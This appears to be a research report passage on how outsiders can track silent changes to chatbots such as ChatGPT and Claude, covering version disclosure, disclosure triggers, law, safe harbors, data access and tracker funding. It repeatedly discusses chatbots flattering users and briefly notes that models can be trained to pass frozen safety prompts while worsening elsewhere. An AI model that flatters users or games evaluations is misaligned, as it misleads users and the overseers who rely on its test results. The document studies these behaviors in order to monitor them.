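A tracker can detect smaller changes if it knows when versions changed. The weekly test of 625 fixed questions has an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise between two waves. If the tracker knows that the provider replaced the model only once, between weeks 8 and 9, it can compare the average of the eight waves before the change with the average of the eight after it. This reduces the chance variation by a factor of √8, so the same questions can detect a rise of about 5 ÷ √8 = 1.8 points. The tracker also makes one planned comparison instead of 52.

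Version identifiers also help trackers narrow down why a chatbot's answers changed. Chishti and colleagues note that a change could come from new weights, revised safety rules, a different serving system or chance. They tested Claude through its website, which showed no fixed version identifiers, so they could record only the visible model name and the time. The code that passed one day and failed the next would have been much better evidence of an update if the two days' results had come with different version numbers.

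Finally, a tracker needs to know the version to tell whether a published safety evaluation applies to the chatbot it is testing. A checkable link between the evaluation and the chatbot is called a chain of custody. Trackers can't assume that an old evaluation applies to a new version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether the model will stay aligned after an update.

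### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much version information companies make public. It has 29 questions for providers and four for companies that host other developers' models. It covers nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. Providers averaged 44% of the available points, and their scores ranged from 8 out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

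| What the provider offers or publishes | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| fixed snapshots that developers can request | 5 of 9 |
| descriptions of changes in a model's behavior | 3 of 9 |
| notes that point out safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
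| the exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| which snapshot the chat app runs | 0 of 7 |
| a way to link an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many of the nine providers describe changes in behavior. The count is four in one sentence, but three in the score printed beside it. The table uses the recorded score, and either count is fewer than half of the providers.

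One rater did all the scoring and a second author audited the evidence, but nobody rescored the providers independently, so it is unclear how often two raters would agree. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. Meta's low score may partly reflect limited access, because its API was behind a waitlist for some of the study. The zeros are more reliable, since a single published counterexample would have disproved them.

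The chat-app result depends on a strict rule that gives no credit for a family name such as "GPT-5". OpenAI's alias for ChatGPT's current model also gets no credit, because it doesn't identify the snapshot. Mistral was the only one of the seven to include chat app updates in its developer changelog.

A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviewed seven developers and six hosts and similarly found no complete chain of custody at any of them. Its probes also showed that behavior could vary with the language of the conversation, the company serving the model and the date. Without a documented version, the researchers could not attribute these differences to a particular cause.

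### Where the chain breaks for GPT-5

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as an example because OpenAI documented it unusually well. A tracker who found flattery in ChatGPT in August 2025 might want to know whether this contradicted the low sycophancy score in GPT-5's system card.

The tracker would first need to know which snapshot had answered, but ChatGPT's router chose between models and the app did not show a dated snapshot. The tracker would then need to match that snapshot to the system card. OpenAI's API offered "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card reports results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" without linking either name to a dated snapshot. Even if OpenAI had published that link, outsiders could not have checked that the weights, system prompt and filters in use were the ones OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's usage policies also apply to the whole service, so the tracker could not have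 determined which rules governed the tested version.

OpenAI's evaluation may have been sound and its score accurate, because the tracker and the company may have measured two different systems. An outsider can't tell whether they did. OpenAI evidently keeps track of such versions, because its October addendum compared an August 15 version with an October 3 one.

Anthropic comes closest to disclosing what trackers need. It states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and developers can request that snapshot by a fixed name. However, some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also have to trust that the name still refers to the same system.

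### What would close the gaps

The simplest improvement is a dated change log that covers system prompts, filters and routing as well as new models. DeepSeek already dates its releases, and xAI already publishes Grok's prompts. Keeping the log would mostly take staff time, but a provider would also lose some freedom to make changes without explaining them. Two of the nine providers publish a machine-readable change log, which would let a tracker match each alarm to an entry automatically.

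A log is more useful if it includes measurements. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly publish results on how well their deployed models follow the developers' own behavioral guidelines, known as model specs. For example, a provider could run the same sycophancy test on every update and publish the score with the log entry, even if the score has not changed.

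**A version stamp on each reply** would help trackers of the chat app most. The stamp could be a short code for the combination of weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules that produced the reply. It should be easy to build, because the provider's servers already select those components. The larger drawback for providers is that stamps would expose A/B tests. If a few percent of accounts showed a different code, users would know that an experiment was under way and might behave differently. Trackers would benefit from that exposure, because they could separate accounts in an experiment from the rest. They could also see which version had answered in conversations donated by users.

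The stamp must cover the whole system. *The Name Is Not the Model* reports that how readily a Gemini model answered harmful requests differed greatly between two access routes with the same dated version name, and also changed substantially within two weeks under that name. The test covered only one model and relied on version names reported by OpenRouter, an intermediary, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it shows why a stamp that identified only the weights could stay the same while behavior changed.

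**Keeping old snapshots available** would let researchers apply new tests to past versions. If OpenAI had kept the April 2025 version of GPT-4o available to them, they could now measure its flattery with better questions and graders. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about a terabyte. Running the model is expensive because it occupies specialized chips. A provider could cut this cost by loading each old snapshot for one day a month, using about 3% of the chip time of continuous service. Limiting access to approved researchers would also keep a withdrawn model away from users it might harm.

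Some retired models remain available through other companies. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, 143 days longer. This gives trackers a little more time to test the model, though another company's filters and settings may make it behave differently.

Replicate, a hosting company, solves part of the identification problem with **content hashes**. A content hash is a short code computed from the files that make up a version, and any change to those files produces a different code. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so a tracker that saved a hash in March can request the same version in June. Computing a hash is quick, but keeping every version available requires paying for storage and chips. With a closed model, outsiders can't recompute the hash and have to trust the company to report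 it honestly. The hash also covers only the files used to compute it, which may not include a filter or router in front of the model.

Finally, trackers lack **an API that matches the app**, with the same model, system prompt, filters, router and tools. Wang and colleagues found that outsiders can't reliably imitate the app by adding circulated system prompts. A provider would have to maintain the matching version and might worry about competitors or spammers using it, but it could give access only to researchers and cap their requests. Trackers should still run a small sample in the real app, because a provider could otherwise make the research version behave better than the public one.

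All of these measures depend on a version staying fixed for a while. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers a coding assistant that keeps learning as it works with users. Such a system would have no lasting version to name. Its provider could save dated copies at regular intervals and label each reply with the date of the latest copy, but a tracker would know only approximately which system had answered.

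### When a change should require disclosure

A disclosure rule needs to define which changes matter. Current rules often use terms such as "substantial modification" without specifying how much a chatbot's behavior must change to qualify. The European Commission's guidelines include a threshold based on computing power, but Abraham and Bucknall note that it applies mainly to fine-tuning, so it misses changes such as a rewritten system prompt.

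They propose three triggers instead. A **capability trigger** requires the provider to repeat its full safety evaluation when an update changes benchmark scores or refusals beyond a set limit, or adds a dangerous capability. A **drift trigger** requires the provider to update its documentation when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from the earlier answers. A **component trigger** requires the provider to record, within a fixed period, any change to something around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the router or the computing allowed for each answer, even if behavior has not visibly changed.

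Applying the triggers to past cases reveals a gap.

| Change | Capability trigger | Drift trigger | Component trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | probably not, since most of OpenAI's tests looked good | only if the prompts drew out flattery | not for new weights, perhaps for the changes to memory |
| OpenAI's emergency system prompt, April 27, 2025 | probably not | perhaps | yes |
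| Grok's altered system prompt, May 2025 | probably not | yes, if someone ran the right prompts that day | yes |
| less default reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | perhaps | perhaps | yes |

The component trigger would have covered OpenAI's emergency repair, but possibly not the update that made the repair necessary. The trigger's list includes only the parts around the model, so only the other two triggers can catch new weights. Those depend on having the right tests, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Adding "any change to the weights" to the component list would close this gap with little effort, because a provider always knows when it has deployed new weights. The fixed prompts should also include requests for personal advice and opinions.

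Small updates can also add up to a large change while each stays below the threshold for disclosure. If a provider must disclose any rise in sycophancy of more than three points, five updates that each add two points would raise it by ten with no disclosure, unless the provider has to compare each version with the last one it disclosed.

A trigger based on an overall score can also miss old problems that an update brings back. To catch them, *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes comparing the old and new versions pair by pair on a frozen set of safety prompts before deciding whether to release, block or escalate the update.

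But a provider can train its model to do well on frozen prompts while the model's behavior gets worse elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they don't expect either to solve the problem completely. Even if providers don't do this, handwritten prompts may not resemble real use, so OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* recommends simulating deployment as realistically as possible before release.

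### The case against disclosing everything

Providers can object that they change their systems too often to announce every adjustment. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, describes regular changes to system prompts, safety layers and routing as essential to improving AI products. It sells hosting, so it has an interest in keeping the freedom to make such changes, but users notified of every server adjustment would soon stop reading the notices.

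In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) make a more careful version of this objection. They are concerned with users who can't understand why a system now answers the same input differently. A doctor may have learned when to trust a diagnostic tool, for example, and an update can make that experience misleading. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that disclosing every change would overwhelm users, while disclosing nothing would leave them relying on outdated knowledge. They propose disclosure thresholds that depend on who needs the information.

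There is a good argument against notifying every user of every change, but it doesn't justify keeping incomplete records. A provider could keep a machine-readable log of every change and send users a short notice only when behavior changes noticeably. Trackers would use the full log, which most people would never open.

Medical-device regulation offers a precedent for handling frequent updates. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a US framework in which a manufacturer specifies in advance what kinds of changes it expects to make to an AI model and how it will keep those changes safe and effective. It also monitors the model's performance in real use. A chatbot company could similarly publish its categories of routine change and the tests each must pass, and give separate notice of any other change.

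Security is a better reason for withholding some details. If a provider announced that it had just weakened a particular filter, attackers would know to target it. The provider could instead describe the change in general terms or delay the details. This reason hardly applies to changes in flattery, because knowing that a chatbot has become more agreeable gives attackers very little help.

Trade secrets matter most for routing rules and the settings that reduce running costs. A version stamp doesn't have to reveal these, because a code can show that something changed without showing what. A provider could also publish a hash of its private configuration combined with a random value to prevent guessing. If a court or regulator later needed the configuration, the provider could produce it along with the random value, and anyone could check that they matched the hash. A match would prove that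 the provider had not altered the record, but not that it had used that configuration.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main rules clearly requires a provider to tell the public that its chatbot has become more flattering. Europe's rules come closest, but most of the information they require goes to regulators.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. Providers can follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, or show by other means that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026.

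The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign it to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep earlier documents until ten years after the model reached the market. The standard form, shown in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, includes a unique model identifier, the names of publicly available versions and evidence of the model's authenticity. This information is close to what trackers need, but companies have to share only part of the documentation with businesses that build on the model, and regulators have to request their part. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation.

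Another part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions on the market and includes the system prompt. They must update the report if a change in the model's capabilities or "propensities" (behavioral tendencies) materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, they must update the report before releasing the changed model. They must also send a new report on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed.

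Flattery is a behavioral tendency, but the code covers it only if it contributes to a "systemic risk". Companies looking for such risks must consider public mental health, among other examples. However, a systemic risk must be specific to highly capable models and have a significant effect on the EU market. A provider could argue that flattery fails the first condition, because weaker models flatter too. The code also requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but defines it as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behavior, which ordinary flattery would rarely do. A severe case like the April 2025 update might qualify as a risk to mental health, but a five-point rise in agreement probably would not.

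The code can also apply after flattery has hurt someone. If a company learns that its model contributed to serious harm to a person's mental health, it must report this to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if the person died. Neither report has to be public. Signatories publish summaries of their model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful models, or a "substantially modified" version of one. But the law mainly addresses catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also focuses on particular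 dangers, such as weapons, serious crimes and models that evade control. Harm that flattery causes in thousands of separate conversations would not fit that definition.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Its public reports cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and types of output, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer might therefore have to report a retrained model but could do so without mentioning that it had become more flattering. Large developers also have considerable control over when a report is due. They must describe how they decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Cooley notes that New York copied these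 requirements from California.

New York could make this test stricter, because its law creates an office that can issue rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But some changes would still fall outside the test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law doesn't treat companies that only host other developers' models as frontier developers. Chauvin and colleagues detected most of their suspected changes at such hosts.

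Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors with access to internal records could check a version history that outside trackers can't see. If the audits focus on catastrophic risk, as the California and New York laws do, auditors would have no particular reason to examine flattery.

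## Permission, access and funding for outside trackers

Outside trackers usually work through ordinary accounts, which the company can close, rather than under a contract like an auditor with inside access. Their funding is usually whatever their founders can find. Better version records would make each test more informative, but trackers would still need permission to run tests and enough money to continue for years.

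### What the terms of service forbid

For their Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall also checked whether providers' terms of service let outsiders benchmark their models, meaning test them systematically and publish the results. They judged that six of the nine providers restrict this.

| Wording | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| explicit limit on benchmarking | Cohere |
| ban on competing uses that could extend to benchmarking | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI |
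| neither | Meta, DeepSeek, AI21 |

Cohere's terms prohibit using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", although Cohere earned the highest share of its available Scorecard points (62.9%). The hosting company Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking". This ban appears to rule out comparisons of hosts like the one by Gao and colleagues, which Together AI passed.

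The other clauses are less clear. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". A university group that publishes a sycophancy score isn't building a chatbot, so on an ordinary reading it doesn't break this rule. The count of six therefore overstates how many providers forbid tracking outright. But the company interprets its terms first, and it can close a tracker's account during a dispute. A tracker might also worry that someone else will train a model on the answers it publishes. It could release them only to researchers who agree not to do this.

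Anthropic enforced its clause against OpenAI in 2025. On August 1 it announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API after learning that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic called the use of Claude Code a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was industry standard.

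Abraham and Bucknall cite the case as evidence that companies can use such clauses against benchmarking. The evidence is weak, because Anthropic objected to a rival developing a competing model and said OpenAI could keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But a spokesperson stated that exception, which isn't in the terms, so a small tracker can't count on getting one. Crouse adds that Anthropic had earlier cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, after rumors that OpenAI might buy it. A tracker with a rival AI company among its owners or funders could face similar suspicion.

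### Suspended accounts

Outside trackers are more likely to have an account suspended than to be sued, though a lawsuit is more frightening. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized existing works, and gave no warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

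These reports come from the researchers' own experience and informal talks with colleagues, so they don't show how common suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues say OpenAI's enforcement is often lax. Most of the research they discuss tries to get forbidden content out of a model, whereas a sycophancy tracker asks about everyday matters such as quarrels and tax bills. Its main risk is that the provider's systems will detect software entering hundreds of prompts. A suspension would harm a tracker more than a one-time study, because the provider may include a replacement account in different experiments, and the tracker could mistake the resulting change in behavior for an update.

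### Safe harbors and their conditions

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two. In the legal safe harbor, the company agrees not to sue good-faith researchers and waives any terms that would forbid their work. The promise covers claims under two US laws in particular, one on unauthorized access to computers and one on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted material. It can't protect anyone from criminal charges.

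The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company agrees not to penalize good-faith research, to offer an appeal when it restricts an account, and to reinstate researchers it wrongly suspended. It also agrees to have research proposals reviewed independently. Longpre and colleagues suggest leaving that review to universities or nonprofits, which would hold their own API keys and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's user data.

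In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or invading their privacy, report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

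Progress since then has been limited. OpenAI extended its own safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, but its announcement named no adopters. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them.

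Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Research on flattery could easily fall outside it, because a chatbot that praises a bad plan has no security flaw.

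Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbor specifically for benchmarking, so that researchers wouldn't depend on each company's goodwill. The safe harbor would protect good-faith work for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest three possible conditions: open methods, no commercial purpose, and notice to the provider within a fixed period. Some of the conditions in these proposals would hinder a tracker unless their drafters adapted them.

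| Condition | Problem for a tracker | Possible fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| confidentiality for 90 days | a weekly series would always be three months out of date | apply the delay only to security flaws |
| open methods | providers could train on the questions | publish retired questions and let a third party inspect the current ones |
| notice to the provider | advance notice could help the provider recognize test accounts | give notice after each wave and before publication |
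| no commercial purpose | trackers could not sell data to support themselves | allow sales if the main results are free |

The best argument against safe harbors is that companies can't easily tell a researcher from someone who wants the forbidden material. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this, and answer that the legal safe harbor protects people based on their conduct, which a court can examine afterward, so people with bad intentions gain nothing by calling themselves researchers. That answer is less convincing for account suspensions, because by the time anyone reviews the case, a person who wanted instructions for a weapon already has them. Approving researchers in advance solves this, but it slows research and lets whoever grants the approval shut out critics.

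In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) support safe harbors only for auditors who follow established good practice, and only if the protections are narrow enough not to leave a gap in liability for harm.

Both objections are weak against a sycophancy tracker. Its questions are harmless, and a company could limit the protection to a fixed number of ordinary prompts each week. Asking the same questions every week would also be a poor way for a competitor posing as a tracker to collect training data.

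### What each level of access can answer

Permission to test an app doesn't include permission to see how the company runs it. The table ranks the main kinds of access by how much the provider has to give up.

| Access | Question it can answer | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary chat account | How does the app treat users, and has that changed? | anyone, within the terms |
| API with dated snapshots and logprobs | Has a supposedly fixed version changed? | customers of some providers |
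| retained old snapshots | How would an earlier version do on a new test? | customers, until the provider retires the snapshot |
| aggregate usage data | How many people does a behavior affect, and do they come back more often? | mostly the provider |
| internal launch records | What did the provider know, and why did it release or keep a version? | the provider, and sometimes courts or auditors |

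Trackers with deeper access still need the shallower kinds. Launch records could show why OpenAI chose an agreeable version of GPT-4o, but not how ChatGPT answers today. In 2025, Anthropic's internal evaluations missed faults that its users had noticed. A tracker limited to one kind of access should choose the chat account.

A chat account alone may not show why a chatbot's behavior changed. Longpre and colleagues point out that if a closed system withholds an answer, an outsider can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined or the interface cut the answer off. Usage data wouldn't identify the cause either, but it could show how many people were affected. If a tracker found that ChatGPT had started siding with users in family quarrels, the number of such conversations would show whether the change reached thousands of users or millions.

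Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for the deepest kind of access. The first level matches the best of current practice. At the second, auditors see more nonpublic information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the company as a whole instead of one model. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Depending on the level, auditors might see a model's internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff.

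These audits would cover what Brundage and colleagues call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI. They could therefore include flattery that keeps people coming back, which the state laws on frontier AI mostly don't cover.

Companies that share nonpublic information with outside assessors usually do so under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Readers then can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Missing evidence can also change conclusions about what a company knew. For example, OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update said that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Employees later told the New York Times that the team checking the model's tone had discussed the problem in that specific version before its release.

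Audits also go out of date. According to Brundage and colleagues, a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when any of them stops being true, with automated monitoring to catch changes between audits. Independent trackers could do part of that monitoring. If an auditor approved a chatbot in March and a tracker flagged a change in May, readers would know that the approval might no longer apply.

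### Access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act could eventually give researchers access to some of OpenAI's own data. Article 40 lets researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. As of early December 2026, they can't yet use it to request data from any stand-alone chatbot. But the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, making it the first generative AI service in this category, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

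ChatGPT qualified because it exceeded the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function alone, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

Article 40 offers two routes, which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe:

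- Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and to judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. A national coordinator has to approve them first, as Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* explains.
- Under Article 40(12), researchers can get data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface without being vetted. This includes researchers at nonprofits.

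The first route looks more useful for questions about engagement. Companies must assess risks that include effects on users' mental well-being, so a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI how return visits changed when it tested a more agreeable version. The second route was designed with public posts in mind, and conversations with ChatGPT are private. The rules could be read to count answers to a researcher's own test questions as publicly accessible, but that reading is untested. If regulators accepted it, the second route would help trackers much more, since it might support automated testing of the app.

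A bigger uncertainty is whether the act covers ordinary chat. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But they also note that the Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network and not the messaging service. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* ("New EU rules for ChatGPT raise questions"), considers the designation defensible and expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it. If the Commission applies it only to the search function, researchers could get data on how ChatGPT chooses its sources but not on whether it flatters people who ask for advice.

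The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries in its search results, draw readers away from news sites.

The act also requires an independent audit every year. However, the companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

### What company programs offer

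Companies run programs for outside researchers, but mostly for purposes other than tracking changes in chatbot behavior. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects a network of outside testers through applications. OpenAI commissions the work and decides who does it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate program for work on safety and misuse.

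Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people whose sole purpose in testing its systems is to find a reportable vulnerability. They must not disclose a vulnerability to third parties or the public without notice from Anthropic, although the company says it fully supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. A weekly sycophancy score doesn't fit this policy well, because there is no single flaw to report and fix.

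Longpre and colleagues welcomed company programs in 2024, especially those with free credits, but found them a poor substitute for independent access. Some programs never told applicants that they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped. Enrolling also has a drawback for trackers, because the provider learns which accounts are theirs.

### What tracking has cost so far

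Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of DailyBench, the benchmark tracker that ended after 40 days, at about $5 a day, or about $200 in total. A full year would have cost about $1,800, which is much harder for a volunteer to afford than for an institution.

Logprob tracking, which looks for shifts in the probabilities behind a model's first word, costs almost nothing to run. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks on all 189 endpoints in the study by Chauvin and colleagues would cost about $26 a year. Most of the cost was in developing the method, which took 416 million model outputs to test. The French National Research Agency supported that work with grants, and the team had computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.

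The Princeton audit, by contrast, used a simple method that took a lot of labor. Student assistants graded 1,120 replies twice each for Kirgis and colleagues, for a total of 2,240 grades. If each grade took three minutes, including any copying and pasting, the work came to 112 hours. At $15 an hour, the rate Jain and colleagues paid their participants, one round would cost about $1,700, and weekly rounds about $87,000 a year.

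None of these projects became a long-term series. The hourly logprob study covered a little over four months, and the near-daily election survey by Cen and colleagues covered about five. Research grants pay for new findings, and another year of the same measurements after the paper is out yields little that a journal would publish.

### A budget for one year

The following estimate is for a tracker that asks each of four chat apps the same 1,370 questions every week. That is enough to detect a five-point rise in sycophancy after correcting for 52 weekly tests. Three accounts per app share the questions, and each account gets the same third every week. At the pace Wang and colleagues set for their software, this takes each account about nine hours a week.

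| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| app subscriptions | 12 accounts at $20 a month | $2,900 |
| API comparison | the same questions to one snapshot per provider, with 300 tokens in and 500 out, at $3 and $12 per million tokens | $2,000 |
| judge and anchor model | 20 hours of rented chip time a week at $3 an hour | $3,100 |
| human checks | 100 conversations a month, three readers each, £1.80 per reading | $8,400 |
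| staff | one full-time researcher who can also maintain the software | $120,000 |
| legal advice, storage and repairs | lump sum | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$146,400** |

Staff costs make up 82% of the total and are also the least certain figure. If they ranged from $90,000 to $200,000, the total would range from about $116,000 to $226,000. Models that reason at length could make the API comparison several times more expensive without changing the total much. Adding a fifth app would cost roughly $2,000 plus some staff time, so a tracker that has already hired someone should cover as many apps as that person can maintain.

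The estimate applies only if the tracker is allowed to automate the apps. Copying 285,000 answers a year by hand, at one minute each, would take about 4,750 hours and add $71,000 at $15 an hour. Cutting the set to 340 questions would reduce the extra cost to about $18,000, but the tracker could then reliably detect only rises of ten points or more. Permission to automate is therefore worth more to this tracker than any discount on API prices.

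### Who could pay

Outside trackers need funding that is independent of the providers and continues after a paper is published. Few sources meet both conditions.

| Source | Independence from providers | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| public research grants | high | a few years at a time |
| government AI institutes | high, but open to political pressure | depends on the government |
| foundations | depends on the donor's ties to AI companies | usually a few years |
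| universities | high | depends on students and on new publications |
| levy on providers | high, if the companies can't choose who gets the money | high, if the law fixes it |
| credits from providers | low | the provider can stop at any time |

Government institutes have an advantage in access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they gave models to government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities. But government priorities can change quickly. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues hoped that the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute would promote safe harbors. The following year the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and CyberScoop describes the Trump administration as showing little interest in AI safety. An institute may also have to keep its results confidential in exchange for access, which would defeat much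 of the purpose of a public tracker.

Universities can supply labor cheaply, as Princeton did with its student graders. But students graduate, and new graders may score the same reply differently. A university is better suited to a long series if a permanent staff member runs it.

Free API credits from providers would save this tracker only about $2,000, or 1.4% of its budget, and the companies could later withdraw them. If the tracker does accept credits, an intermediary should distribute them. The US National AI Research Resource, a public program, already passes on credits from AI developers, so the developer doesn't have to choose which researchers benefit.

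A levy would be the hardest source of funding to set up but the most reliable. If the four providers split the whole budget equally, each would pay $36,600 a year, a trivial sum for companies of their size. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, gets most of its money from mandatory fees of this kind. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

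Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. A tracker could adopt both rules at no cost. It could also ask a foundation to fund its first two or three years. A levy would need legislation and a public grant might take a year to arrive, and any waves of data missed in the meantime could not be collected later.
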